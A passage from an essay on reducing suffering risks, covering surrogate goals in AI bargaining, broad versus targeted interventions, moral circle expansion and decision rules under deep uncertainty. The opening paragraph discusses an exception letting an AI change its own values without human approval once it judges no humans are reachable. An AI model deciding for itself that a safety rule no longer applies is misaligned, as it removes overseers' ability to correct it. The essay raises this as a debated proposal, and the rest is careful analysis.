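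People could also rule out SPIs by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a seemingly obvious precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everybody, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. Developers may be harder to convince, since the exception would let an AI decide when a safety rule no longer applied.

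Surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has the surrogate goal will set its demands carefully, because it cares about what its rivals will threaten. But if it sets its demands first, knowing that it will later deflect every threat to something worthless, it has little reason to moderate them. Advice to delay commitments could therefore undermine the SPI, while advice to hurry could lead developers to lock in a crude version.

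DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs even if nobody intervenes, which limits how much good promoting them can do. He still considers promoting them worthwhile because the stakes are large and an early mistake could remove the option of using them. In the summer of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk went further and described SPIs as one of the most robust levers against catastrophic AI conflict. But the argument is strongest for SPIs that parties have already adopted with their demands unchanged. A campaign to get AI companies to adopt SPIs has side effects that the theorems don't cover.

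The Center's plans partly account for this. DiGiovanni wants to start by testing current models for narrow, unmistakable failures, such as misunderstanding what an SPI is or recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives. His guide *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how he might run the tests. Correcting a model's misunderstanding is less likely to change its demands than retraining how it bargains. But it may also achieve less, because such failures might occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations. Nobody knows, either, how well results from current models will apply to the systems that might one day fight.

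## Broad interventions

Making AI systems less spiteful, or changing how they bargain, helps mainly in futures where powerful AI systems threaten or fight one another. Someone who doubts that anyone can predict this far in advance which futures to prepare for may prefer to improve something that matters in many of them, such as how well people cooperate or how much they care about suffering.

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguished broad from targeted attempts to influence the long-term future. Targeted attempts aim at more specific results, while broad ones rely on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects, which are indirect consequences that spread from person to person. For example, if a doctor cures a child's blindness, the parents have more free time, the school spends less on teaching the child, and the child grows up to be more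 productive, all of which affects other people. Beckstead gives better education for talented young people as an example of a very broad attempt and stopping an asteroid as a very targeted one. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls in between.

For s-risks, DiGiovanni describes broad efforts as those that act on factors likely to be involved in several pathways, including pathways nobody can specifically anticipate. This is stricter than Beckstead's definition. Educating talented people surely has many ripple effects, but it counts as a broad intervention against s-risks only if we have some reason to think those effects make s-risks less likely. Beckstead wrote that nobody knew how strongly the ripple effects of ordinary actions influence the far future, or how good that influence is.

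### Causal steps and causal paths

People use "broad" to mean several things. In *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?*, Wiblin (2015) lists six possible meanings, including how long the chain of causes is, how many separate routes lead to the goal, and how many different futures the intervention would work in. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt (2015) calls an intervention indirect if it takes many causal steps to reach its goal, and broad if it can reach the goal by many causal paths.

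The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* gives promoting peace as an example of an intervention with many paths and many steps, since peace could make a global catastrophe less likely in countless ways, each involving a long series of events. Distributing bednets against malaria has one path with three steps: a charity hands out the nets, people hang them up, and the nets keep mosquitoes away.

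A plan that depends on a single long chain of steps is narrow, even though a general starting point and a remote goal can make it sound broad. For example, someone might fund a philosophy course in the hope that one of the students will become a diplomat and persuade governments to ban simulations of suffering animals. Cotton-Barratt is particularly suspicious of plans like this, because a mistake at any step could ruin them.

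He also thinks that direct, narrow interventions should normally meet a higher standard of proof because evidence about them is easier to get. That seems fair to a charity that could easily run a trial and hasn't. But a broad intervention needs no less evidence to be robust. If getting that evidence is impractical, we may have to decide without it, though we are then more likely to be wrong.

Whether an intervention is broad also depends on its goal. Wiblin puts the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, among his *broader* examples because he considers it as a way to empower people in general. Bednets prevent malaria in one way, but they can help make a population richer and better educated in many ways. In the sense relevant here, an intervention is broad if it affects many pathways to s-risks, and a project can be very broad in other respects without affecting any of them.

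### What extra paths protect against

Suppose a targeted project relies on one path that has a 20% chance of being real, and a broad project has five paths, each with an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one of the five is real is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so the broad project is much less likely to achieve nothing.

A broad project isn't necessarily more effective than a targeted one. Suppose there are five equally likely paths to suffering, and exactly one will occur. If the targeted project would prevent 100 units of suffering on one path, and the broad project would use the same effort to prevent 20 units on any of the five, both prevent 20 units in expectation. A risk-neutral altruist so far has no reason to prefer either.

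The five paths are also unlikely to be independent. If they all begin with the same step, and that step has a 50% chance of working, the chance of achieving anything falls to about 34%. Worse, Wiblin points out that a plan to improve humanity's ability to forecast might have many paths to better decisions, but if better forecasting turned out to be harmful, everything that followed from it would be undesirable too. Having many paths would then spread the harm further. He warns that people who call their plans broad or robust usually ignore their uncertainty about whether the more distant parts of the chain are good.

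A better argument for breadth is that it may help with dangers nobody has thought of. Baumann suspects that the known scenarios make up only a small fraction of s-risks. Blocking one known pathway does little about the rest, whereas a more compassionate or cooperative civilisation might notice and deal with new dangers as they arise. In the calculation above, this would give the broad project benefits that its designers never counted.

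DiGiovanni gives a reason to expect such benefits from improving people's values. He argues that the agents who hold most of the power in the future would prevent s-risks if they were sufficiently motivated, so every s-risk requires a lack of motivation. This is nearly right, but good motives don't always prevent disasters. Two AI systems that both hate war can still fight one if they misjudge each other's demands, and in a near miss, developers who try to make an AI care about suffering end up causing it. Better values would probably help with many unforeseen dangers, but they could also introduce some.

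### The altruist of 1800

Nobody can test how broad interventions affect the far future, so their defenders look to the past. Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. The altruist would know nothing of game theory or computing and very little of modern economics or biology. If he chose to work on one specific problem that would matter centuries later, he would almost certainly pick the wrong one. But he might guess that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone would be important. Tomasik thinks promoting these may have been close to the best thing the altruist could do, and may still be among the best options today.

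The EA Forum page collects similar stories. Beckstead imagines somebody in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future generations to have rapid long-distance communication. Drafting designs would be useless, but he could help by becoming a teacher or defending science against political and religious threats. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman of 1500 who worries about the end of humanity and so spends his life researching the Devil. He would have done more good by contributing to economic growth or making scientific discoveries.

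All three stories suggest that specific guesses about the distant future usually fail, but they differ on what to do instead. In Branwen's story, the Englishman should have promoted growth and science, which Tomasik deliberately leaves off his list. The stories were also written in hindsight, by people who knew which specific guesses to ridicule. Someone in 1800 could have chosen a very good specific cause by joining the campaign against the slave trade.

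Beckstead's story relies on later generations wanting telephones as much as his reader did. This is a safe assumption about telephones but not about preventing s-risks, because many s-risks could result from later generations not caring enough. Tomasik thinks the main danger in leaving hard questions to our successors is that they may not care about the same things we do, however intelligent they are.

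The philosopher Toby Ord, whose reply the EA Forum page summarises, thinks that comparisons with earlier centuries mislead for another reason. Most of the risk to humanity's survival now comes from technologies developed since the mid-20th century. We can work on making them safer, which nobody in 1800 could have done. The same seems true of s-risks from AI systems like those that already exist. But for dangers that depend on technologies nobody has imagined, we are in much the same position as Tomasik's altruist.

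DiGiovanni objects to the comparison in his 2025 essays on unawareness. What worked on Earth between 1800 and today is good evidence about what will work in the far future only if similar causes are at work in both. For the past two centuries, human welfare has depended mostly on social and economic forces acting on human biology, so it isn't surprising that peace and reflection kept helping. Total welfare across the cosmos may depend instead on how superintelligent systems settle space, or on acausal trade between civilisations that never meet. DiGiovanni accepts that past success is some evidence, but considers it weak.

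Even the record on Earth looks worse if we include animals. DiGiovanni notes that, arguably, the stability of modern civilisation made factory farming possible, and dictators who reflected on utopian philosophies made the atrocities of the 20th century worse. An altruist in 1800 who cared about chickens as well as people might be appalled by the results of two centuries of progress.

DiGiovanni argues against following weak evidence merely because it is better than none. On this view, we have to combine it with everything else we know about an intervention, and the rest is far too imprecise for a small addition to determine whether the intervention does more good than harm. For example, if an intervention's value lies between −35 and +40, and its good historical record adds one unit, the new range is −34 to +41, which still includes both negative and positive values.

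This means that the example of the altruist of 1800 can't show that peace and wisdom are robustly good for reducing s-risks, so we have to examine how particular broad interventions would work. The same problem applies to targeted interventions, which also have to work in a future unlike the past, and most of which have no historical record.

### Widening the moral circle

Moral circle expansion, or extending moral consideration to more kinds of beings, is a broad intervention because it works through people's values. Baumann (2021) argues in *How can we reduce s-risks?* that the values of future decision-makers are probably the most fundamental influence on how the future goes. If they cared about suffering regardless of the victim's species or what its mind was made of, they would be less likely to overlook vast numbers of victims who couldn't speak for themselves. *Why I prioritize moral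 circle expansion* tentatively ranks moral circle expansion above preventing human extinction through AI alignment.

The most serious objection to moral circle expansion is that it may lead people to create more of the beings they care about. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Vinding quotes Tomasik's observation that most people who care about wild animals conclude that we should preserve their habitats, even though the animals suffer enormously there. Some people who include farm animals in their moral circle still think it is good to breed them for food if their lives contain more happiness than suffering.

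Suppose that, by default, a future civilisation creates 100 billion digital minds, of which 5% are miserable. Suppose also that a successful campaign for digital minds would lead people to treat them better, so that only 2% are miserable, but also to value them more and create 300 billion of them. The number of miserable minds would then be 6 billion instead of 5 billion. If the campaign only doubled the population, the number would be 4 billion. The campaign would reduce suffering here as long as it increased the population by a factor of less than two and a half, and nobody knows how large the increase would be.

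Vinding shows that even apparently strict moral standards could permit an immense amount of suffering. A civilisation might accept one day of the worst suffering in exchange for ten years of the most sublime happiness. If it created 10³⁰ beings who each lived for a hundred years, their lives would total 10³² years. One day in ten years is about one part in 3,650, so the civilisation would accept roughly 3 × 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering. If it demanded a million billion times more happiness in return, it would still accept more than ten thousand billion years. These are upper limits on what its principles allow, and the actual amount could be far lower, but the example shows that including a being in the moral circle may not protect it.

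*Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* takes the objection further and suggests that people who think it wrong to create new lives may have reason to promote narrower moral circles. Vinding considers it possible but fairly unlikely that a narrower circle would lead to less suffering. Leaving beings out of the circle would make people less keen to create them for their own sake, but would also remove a reason to spare them when they are useful as workers or experimental subjects.

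A wider moral circle could also make a near miss worse. If developers train an AI to care about more kinds of minds and it increases their suffering by mistake, it will have more victims. A campaign that people find too extreme could also provoke a backlash. Baumann worries that a backlash might be permanent, and that severe conflict involving altruistic movements could itself cause s-risks.

Vinding's main safeguard is to expand the moral circle and deepen people's concern for suffering at the same time. In the digital minds example, people who were especially worried about suffering would hesitate to create 300 billion minds when 2% of them would be miserable. He still expects moral circle expansion to do considerable good on its own, but considers it less robust than the combination.

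*Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) recommends that animal advocates avoid a backlash by concentrating on laws and institutions instead of telling individuals what to eat. In a 2017 survey, almost half of Americans supported a ban on factory farming and slaughterhouses, though supporting a ban in a survey requires no sacrifice. Vinding also suggests that people may be more open to protecting future beings than present ones, since this doesn't require anyone to change their diet. Advocacy for future minds would also address suffering risks more directly, as long as it didn't mainly persuade people to create such minds.

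### Promoting concern for suffering

The combined strategy relies on suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Spreading these views is also a broad intervention by itself. It addresses the main flaw in moral circle expansion, because people who hold these views are less likely to accept great suffering for the sake of a larger population.

But the intervention can provoke people who disagree. Vinding believes that humanity's values are already fairly close to suffering-focused ones, since most people agree that suffering is bad and worth preventing. Values could therefore get much worse than they are now, and pushing people away from concern for suffering may do many times more harm than drawing them closer would do good. If it does five times as much harm, advocates would have to attract five people for every one they put off just to break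 even, so a provocative campaign might win many supporters and still do more harm than good.

Promoting suffering-focused ethics could also produce reckless followers. DiGiovanni is concerned that people may associate it with pure consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action matter. Someone who combined the two might do something disastrous while trying to reduce as much suffering as possible based on a flawed model of the world. Naive interventions are dangerous for the same reason, but such a person might also be willing to lie or use force.

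Vinding therefore argues that anyone who wants to reduce suffering should follow firm principles such as honesty, non-aggression and obedience to reasonably just laws. He cites the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, who points out that people who treat such principles as rules of thumb will tend to break them when it suits them, even if they weigh the consequences sincerely. Psychologists have also found that most people trust those who stick to firm principles more than those who decide each case by its consequences, so ruthless advocates would find it harder to cooperate with others.

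These principles protect against recklessness only in people who adopt them. Advocates can always explain their reasons for caution, but they can't control what their audience remembers. DiGiovanni suggests promoting philosophical reflection in ways that open-minded people of many views would endorse, for example by presenting thought experiments that the literature has neglected. He also mentions arguing against pure retribution, the idea that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. Persuading people to reject this idea would address fewer pathways to s-risks, but it wouldn't require them to accept a whole new ethical theory.

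### When opposing efforts cancel out

People who promote opposing values can waste their efforts by cancelling each other out, as the rival lobbyists on space exploration do. A campaign can also backfire, as it would if spending $1,000 on one set of values led equally persuasive opponents to spend $1,500 on theirs.

People with opposed values can sometimes make a deal instead of working against each other, which philosophers call moral trade. Vinding describes a Republican and a Democrat who each plan to give $1,000 to their own party but could agree to give it to a charity they both support. Even if each thinks $1,000 would do more good at their own party, both may prefer the deal because the charity receives $2,000 and the opposing party gets $1,000 less.

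Someone who wants to reduce suffering and someone who wants a large, flourishing civilisation could work together to prevent conflicts that both would hate, instead of arguing over whether to settle space. Neither would have to change their values. Vinding suggests that people trying to reduce suffering should look for methods that most others are willing to support.

Moral trade requires trust, because either side could take the benefits and then break its promise. It can also damage the traders' reputations. A Democrat who agrees not to support the party may look disloyal to other Democrats, and observers may conclude that people who trade over moral questions will sell their principles. Vinding thinks these risks are a reason to be careful with such deals, but not to avoid cooperation in general.

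For broad interventions, the larger difficulty is finding someone to make a deal with. A charity that promotes suffering-focused ethics might provoke opposition from thousands of people who don't belong to any organisation and can't make promises for one another. The charity can then only try to choose a message that gives them less to oppose.

### Political reform

Reducing political polarisation and strengthening institutions don't require anyone to change their moral views. Baumann argues that severe polarisation makes fair compromise harder, undermines trust in public institutions and tends to worsen conflicts. Vinding compares polarisation to an arms race, in which individuals gain status in their own group by distancing themselves from the other side, but everyone ends up worse off. The remedies Baumann lists include voting reform, public service broadcasting, compulsory voting and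 citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people discuss policy.

DiGiovanni describes several ways better politics could reduce s-risks. If compromise were more common, even a minority of voters who cared about powerless beings could win protection for them. More cooperation between countries would slow technological races, and more stable democracies would be harder for malevolent people to take over. These paths don't all depend on the same account of how an s-risk would happen.

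The effects of broad interventions depend on how people use the improved institutions. Compromise gives more influence to every minority, including people who want to punish wrongdoers harshly or fill other planets with wildlife. Making institutions more stable can also preserve bad laws, such as laws that treat digital minds as property. One reason for optimism is that hardly anyone favours severe suffering, so it should be relatively easy to agree on preventing it.

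Political reform seems less likely to provoke intense opposition than trying to change people's ethics, as long as its supporters don't use it to help one party. But a small group may not achieve much through it. Vinding thinks promoting cooperation throughout society probably isn't very tractable, and doubts that it should be the main use of extra resources. DiGiovanni notes that many people already try to reduce polarisation because they want better government. Ord estimates that broad work in general receives tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow work on risks to humanity's survival.

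Institutions also change slowly. DiGiovanni expects reforming them to be most useful if lock-in is a long way off or impossible to prevent. Baumann points out that even then, the worst futures may be ones where things we take for granted, such as the rule of law, have broken down. He suggests research on how laws against threats and extortion could apply to new kinds of actors, and on rules for settling space, which he thinks currently lacks a coherent framework. These projects might stay useful through greater changes in circumstances than a better voting system would, but they are more targeted.

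### Cooperation and wisdom before capability

Political reform is one way to promote cooperation, which Tomasik considers among the most robust goals available. Some evidence that cooperation is valuable in many different situations comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. Vinding describes computer tournaments of this game run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In a simple version, the winning strategy cooperated at first and then betrayed only players who had betrayed it. When Axelrod added random mistakes, a strategy that forgave 10% of betrayals did better in the long run, because it stopped one mistake from causing endless retaliation.

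These strategies did well against many kinds of opponents without knowing much about them, but they depend on players meeting again. An AI system or dictator about to gain permanent control has much less reason to fear retaliation, so the result applies least to the situations central to concerns about lock-in.

Tomasik is less confident about helping people achieve whatever they want. In a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead proposed four robustly good goals: better coordination between people, greater capability to achieve their goals, better motives, and better access to information. In his response, Tomasik agrees about coordination and motives but has doubts about information and especially capability, because both can speed up dangerous technologies as well as safety measures.

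For example, suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 40 years, but institutions able to manage it will take 50 years to develop. For ten years, people will have the technology without the institutions. If economic growth doubles the speed of technological progress and does nothing for institutions, the gap grows to 30 years. If instead institutional progress becomes 25% faster and technological progress stays the same, the institutions will be ready in 40 years, when the technology arrives.

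Beckstead argued in the talk that growth helps institutions too. He quoted the economist Benjamin Friedman, who found that rising living standards more often than not make societies more tolerant and democratic. He also pointed out that faster technology brings faster countermeasures. If growth doubled the speed of everything in the example, the technology would arrive in 20 years and the institutions in 25, so the dangerous period would shrink to five years. Tomasik accepts that growth has these good effects but thinks it is unclear whether they outpace the risks that growth also accelerates.

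Many of the effects of growth may not matter for s-risks. Beckstead distinguishes speeding up history from changing it. For example, if Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later. A broad intervention that only makes the same future arrive sooner leaves s-risks about as likely as before. To reduce s-risks, it has to change what people eventually do, or at least the order in which they acquire new powers and learn to control them.

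Wisdom seems more likely to do this, but people who give unusual weight to suffering can't be sure that a wiser civilisation would share their priorities. Tomasik admits that such a civilisation might cause great suffering by spreading life across the cosmos. He still thinks greater wisdom is probably good by these people's standards, because wise people would be more likely to sympathise with a minority's concerns and see the advantages of compromise. He compares this to democracy, which is better in expectation than a randomly chosen dictator even for people who usually lose elections. He acknowledges that the conclusion is less secure for people with unusual values.

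Anyone promoting wisdom also needs a way to tell whether they are succeeding. If "wisdom" means whatever leads people to make better decisions, more of it is good almost by definition, but nobody can measure it directly. Tomasik suggests indicators such as the number of publications in philosophy and the social sciences, or the length of Wikipedia articles about those fields. These are easy to measure, but a project could increase all of them without making anyone wiser.

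## Weighing backfire risk against dependence on one causal model

Targeted interventions have fewer ways to backfire, while broad ones depend less on any one causal model being right. DiGiovanni describes this trade-off in his survey and finds it unclear which class to favour after accounting for "deep uncertainty".

The term "deep uncertainty" comes from policy analysis. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty* reproduces the definition by Marchau, Walker and colleagues, who published a book on decision-making under deep uncertainty in 2019. Uncertainty is deep when experts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, the wider context of a system, how the system works, or which outcomes matter and how much. Policy analysts have proposed rules for choosing without agreed probabilities. These rules rank targeted and broad work differently, even given the same estimates of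 what each would achieve.

### One set of payoffs, different verdicts

Suppose a funder can support a targeted project or a broad one, and the value of each depends on whether a particular causal model is right. The figures below are invented and are in units of suffering prevented.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted project | 100 | −10 |
| Broad project | 30 | 15 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

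The targeted project blocks an important pathway if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, it blocks nothing and its side effects still do some harm. The broad project also works through other pathways, so it keeps half its value when the model is wrong. For now, the table assumes that the broad project can't backfire, so it covers only one side of the trade-off.

A funder who is willing to assign a probability *p* to the model being right can compare expected values. The targeted project is worth 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 10. The broad project is worth 30*p* + 15(1 − *p*), or 15*p* + 15. The targeted project has the higher expected value when 95*p* is more than 25, which means *p* is above about 0.26, so it can be the better choice even if its model is probably wrong.

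A funder who doesn't want to choose a value for *p* can use a rule that looks only at the payoffs:

| Rule | Targeted | Broad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case: choose the option with the highest minimum payoff | −10 | 15 | Broad |
| Minimax regret: choose the option with the smallest maximum regret | 25 | 70 | Targeted |
| Never below zero: accept only options that do no net harm in either case | Fails | Passes | Broad |

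Regret is the gap between what an option achieves and what the best available option would have achieved in the same circumstances. If the model is right, the broad project has a regret of 100 − 30 = 70 units. If the model is wrong, the targeted project has a regret of 15 − (−10) = 25 units. Minimax regret favours the targeted project because its largest possible regret is smaller. The best-worst-case rule compares only the projects' worst outcomes, so it would still favour the broad project if the targeted one could prevent a million units.

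"Never below zero" is a simple form of robust satisficing. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose first deciding what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. If the funder thinks anything above zero is good enough, only the broad project qualifies in both cases, but if the threshold is 50 units, the broad project never qualifies and the targeted one sometimes does.

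Policy analysts usually apply such rules to far more than two cases. Around 2000, researchers at RAND developed a method called Robust Decision Making. Analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions, look for policies that do reasonably well across the results, and finally search for futures in which the recommended policy fails. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example by Robalino and Lempert, who compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They measured each policy's regret under 1,611 sets of assumptions, which represented a much larger range of plausible futures. The combination could do better than taxes alone if, among other things, people had varied preferences and could learn about a technology by adopting it.

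Nobody has a comparable simulation of the pathways to s-risks. In the table, "model is wrong" covers every future in which the pathway is mistaken, and some of those might be far worse than −10. Mogensen and Thorstad present a scale by Walker and colleagues that distinguishes scenario uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, from recognised ignorance, where even the basis for writing scenarios is weak. The rules above require a list of cases, and work on s-risks is arguably closer to recognised ignorance, so passing one of these tests shows less than it would for a carbon tax.

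Regret also has the drawback of depending on the other options available. Suppose the funder learns of a third project, aimed at a different pathway and worth 0 if the original model is right and 90 if it is wrong. The largest possible regret is now 100 for the targeted project, 75 for the broad one and 100 for the new one. Minimax regret now favors the broad project over the targeted one, although neither has changed and the rule doesn't recommend the new project.

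Mogensen and Thorstad criticise regret-based versions of robust satisficing for this kind of sensitivity. The RAND researchers defend regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this concern less weight and prefer a fixed threshold, especially where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if it had already become unavoidable and nobody had reason for regret. The same seems true of an s-risk. But someone has to choose the fixed threshold, and the funder's verdict changes between thresholds of 0 and 50.

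### When the probability is uncertain too

The evidence might support any probability between 0.1 and 0.5 that the model is right. Across that range, the targeted project's expected value rises from 1 to 45, and the broad project's from 16.5 to 22.5. The broad project is better at the low end and the targeted one at the high end, so the maximality rule permits either. It rules out doing nothing, because both projects have a positive expected value throughout the range.

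Funders who want a verdict can use a stricter rule. If they compare only the lowest expected values, they will choose the broad project (16.5 versus 1). If they average the lowest and highest, they will choose the targeted one (23 versus 19.5). Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules give too much weight to the most extreme probability distributions, since the rest of the range doesn't affect the result.

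An alternative is to treat each probability in the range as a voter. Under Starr's domain criterion, each voter supports the option with the highest expected value, and the targeted project wins with about 59% of the range. But if the targeted project came in two slightly different versions, each best on half of that 59%, they would get about 30% each and lose to the broad project's 41%, even though the options had hardly changed. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robust satisficing avoids this problem because it works like approval voting, in which people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. With a threshold of 15 units, the broad project is acceptable across the whole range and the targeted one across about 68% of it. With a threshold of 20, those shares fall to 42% and 57%, so the targeted project wins.

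Counting votes also seems to bring back the precise probabilities that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. If every value from 0.1 to 0.5 gets equal weight, the average is 0.3, and the funder might as well have used 0.3 from the start. Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer based on one view of imprecise credences, which holds that no single value in the range is correct, so a value's share of the votes isn't its probability of being correct. They aren't sure how persuasive this is. It also doesn't help analysts who count scenarios instead, since exactly one scenario will turn out to be true.

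Whether the targeted project meets the "never below zero" standard also depends on whether the standard is applied to outcomes or to expected value. The project fails on outcomes, because it does harm if the model is wrong, but it passes on expected value at every probability from 0.1 to 0.5. People who agree that an intervention should be "robustly positive" could therefore disagree about this project even if they accept the same figures.

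### When the broad project can backfire

The example so far assumes that the broad project will certainly do some good, which leaves out DiGiovanni's main concern about such work. Suppose instead that its effect could be up to 40 units better or worse than the original table shows. Its effect would then range from −10 to 70 if the causal model is right, and from −25 to 55 if it is wrong.

| Rule | Broad project always helps | Broad project may backfire |
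|---|---|---|
| Expected value, if errors average out to zero | Targeted if *p* is above 0.26 | Targeted if *p* is above 0.26 |
| Best worst case | Broad | Doing nothing |
| Minimax regret | Targeted | Targeted |
| Never below zero | Broad | Doing nothing |
| Maximality, with *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 | Either project | Either project, but only the targeted one is sure to beat doing nothing |

Someone who thinks the errors are as likely to be good as bad has no reason to change their mind, because the averages are still 30 and 15. For anyone unwilling to assume this, the broad project has lost its main attraction, which was that it seemed robust. It did good whether or not the model was right, but only if its side effects were harmless. Its expected value could now be anywhere from −23.5 to 62.5. Moral circle expansion is closer to this version of the project than to the original, since nobody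 knows whether it would lead to more miserable minds or fewer.

The targeted project has only a slim advantage, though. At a probability of 0.1 its expected value is 1 unit, so if its own side effects could be 2 units worse than expected, its sign would be unclear too. If better evidence raised the bottom of the range to 0.3, its expected value would be at least 23 units, and it would stay positive even if unforeseen side effects reduced it by 20. Research on the pathway can therefore make a targeted project both safer and more likely to work.

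### Why the most promising model disappoints

The 100 units in the table are probably an overestimate. Someone looking for a targeted intervention will usually consider many pathways and choose the one with the highest estimated benefit. But an estimate can be the highest because the project is good or because the estimate is too optimistic, so the chosen project tends to achieve less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and showed that the shortfall can be substantial.

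The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. The errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 whichever option ranks highest. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, explains that the disappointment grows with the number of options and reaches about two standard deviations when there are thirty. In a correction to the original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that it shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which option ranks highest.

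The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with what is known about similar options. If the true values of similar options average *m*, the adjusted estimate is

*m* + *w* × (original estimate − *m*),

where *w* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error. The noisier the estimate, the closer *w* is to zero and the more the estimate moves towards the average.

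Suppose that, among projects whose causal models are right, true benefits average 20 units with a standard deviation of 30. The estimate of 100 for the targeted project has an error with a standard deviation of 60, so *w* is 900/(900 + 3,600) = 0.2 and the adjusted estimate is 36. The estimate of 30 for the broad project has an error with a standard deviation of 15, so *w* is 0.8 and the adjusted estimate is 28. With 36 and 28 in the table and the other figures unchanged, the targeted project has the higher expected value only when *p* is above about 0.76, compared with 0.26 before.

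The adjustment changes the comparison so much because one estimate is noisier than the other. If they were equally noisy, both would move towards the average by the same proportion and keep their order. So the optimizer's curse counts against targeted work only to the extent that its estimates are noisier or its advocates have searched through more possibilities.

There is also no good way to find *m* for s-risk interventions. A charity evaluator can look at how earlier health programmes turned out, but nobody has measured the benefit of any completed s-risk project. If similar projects did harm on average, say with *m* = −20, the same adjustment would reduce the targeted project's 100 to 4.

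Specific models can be too optimistic even if nobody has searched for the best one. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses the economist Robin Hanson's argument for paying to have one's body frozen after death. Hanson listed ten propositions that together support doing so, and gave each a probability of between 50% and 80%. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is between 0.1% and 11%. Karnofsky points out that this estimate would be far too high if one of the propositions had a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson had missed a necessary condition that was unlikely to hold.

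Leaving a necessary condition out of an estimate of success can only make the estimate too high, while leaving out another route to the same goal makes it too low. But people who design a targeted intervention concentrate on one route, so they are more likely to have overlooked something that route needs than another way the goal could be reached by accident.

### How uncertainty reduces large differences

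Estimates of far-future benefits can differ by much more than the 100 and 30 in the table. If the targeted project could prevent a million units, it would have the higher expected value whenever *p* was above about one in 40,000. Its backfire risk and the quality of its model would then hardly affect the comparison.

Baumann gives a reason to distrust such large differences in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*. Suppose our best guess is that one project will spare a billion beings from suffering and another will spare a thousand. The first looks a million times better. But if there is a 10% chance that the second also somehow helps a billion, it helps

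0.1 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 100,000,900

beings in expectation, which is about a tenth of a billion. The difference has shrunk from a factor of a million to a factor of ten. It would also be ten if the larger project helped 10⁵⁰ beings and the smaller one had a 10% chance of doing the same.

Suppose the broad project in the table also has a 10% chance of preventing a million units, whether or not the model is right. The targeted project then needs a *p* of about 0.1 instead of one in 40,000, so the quality of its model matters again.

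Baumann thinks a probability like 10% is often reasonable because we are confused about so much, such as which beings are conscious and whether our decisions correlate with those of others across the universe. By his rough estimate, anyone who claims that one intervention is many orders of magnitude better than another needs to be at least 99% confident that no such question could overturn the claim.

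Baumann credits Max Daniel with the objection that uncertainty can increase differences as well as reduce them. If one project definitely helps a thousand beings, and another helps either a thousand or 10⁵⁰, the uncertain one is vastly better in expectation. Baumann replies that the example works only if we are certain the first project can't also affect an astronomical number. His reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on the 10% figure. If the chance is one in a thousand, the difference is a factor of a thousand, and there is no obvious way to choose between these figures.

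Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion by considering side effects. Work on almost any subject can produce tools and insights that help with other subjects, so he doubts that one intellectual project is astronomically better than another. He thinks research on reducing future suffering is probably many times more important than research on dung beetles. Still, he would rather have 1,000 papers on each than 1,001 on future suffering and none on dung beetles.

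These arguments compare how much good different projects do, and Baumann makes an exception for projects that might do harm. If we don't know whether a project reduces or increases suffering, its expected value may be close to zero, and a robustly positive project can then be many orders of magnitude better. For example, a project with a 50.0001% chance of helping a billion beings and a 49.9999% chance of harming a billion helps a net 2,000 in expectation. A project that reliably helps a million is 500 times better. Baumann adds that the ratio is so large only because the divisor is close to zero.

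Nobody could estimate a probability as precisely as 50.0001%, so in practice the ratio would be unknown and could even be negative. In choosing between targeted and broad work, whether the work helps or harms can therefore matter far more than its scale. A funder told that one project would help a thousand times as many beings as another should probably reduce that figure, then spend more time working out which project is more likely to backfire.

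### Cluster thinking

Every calculation so far has combined its considerations in a single model. Karnofsky calls this sequence thinking, and contrasts it with cluster thinking, in which people reach a conclusion from each of several perspectives and limit how much the less reliable perspectives influence the decision.

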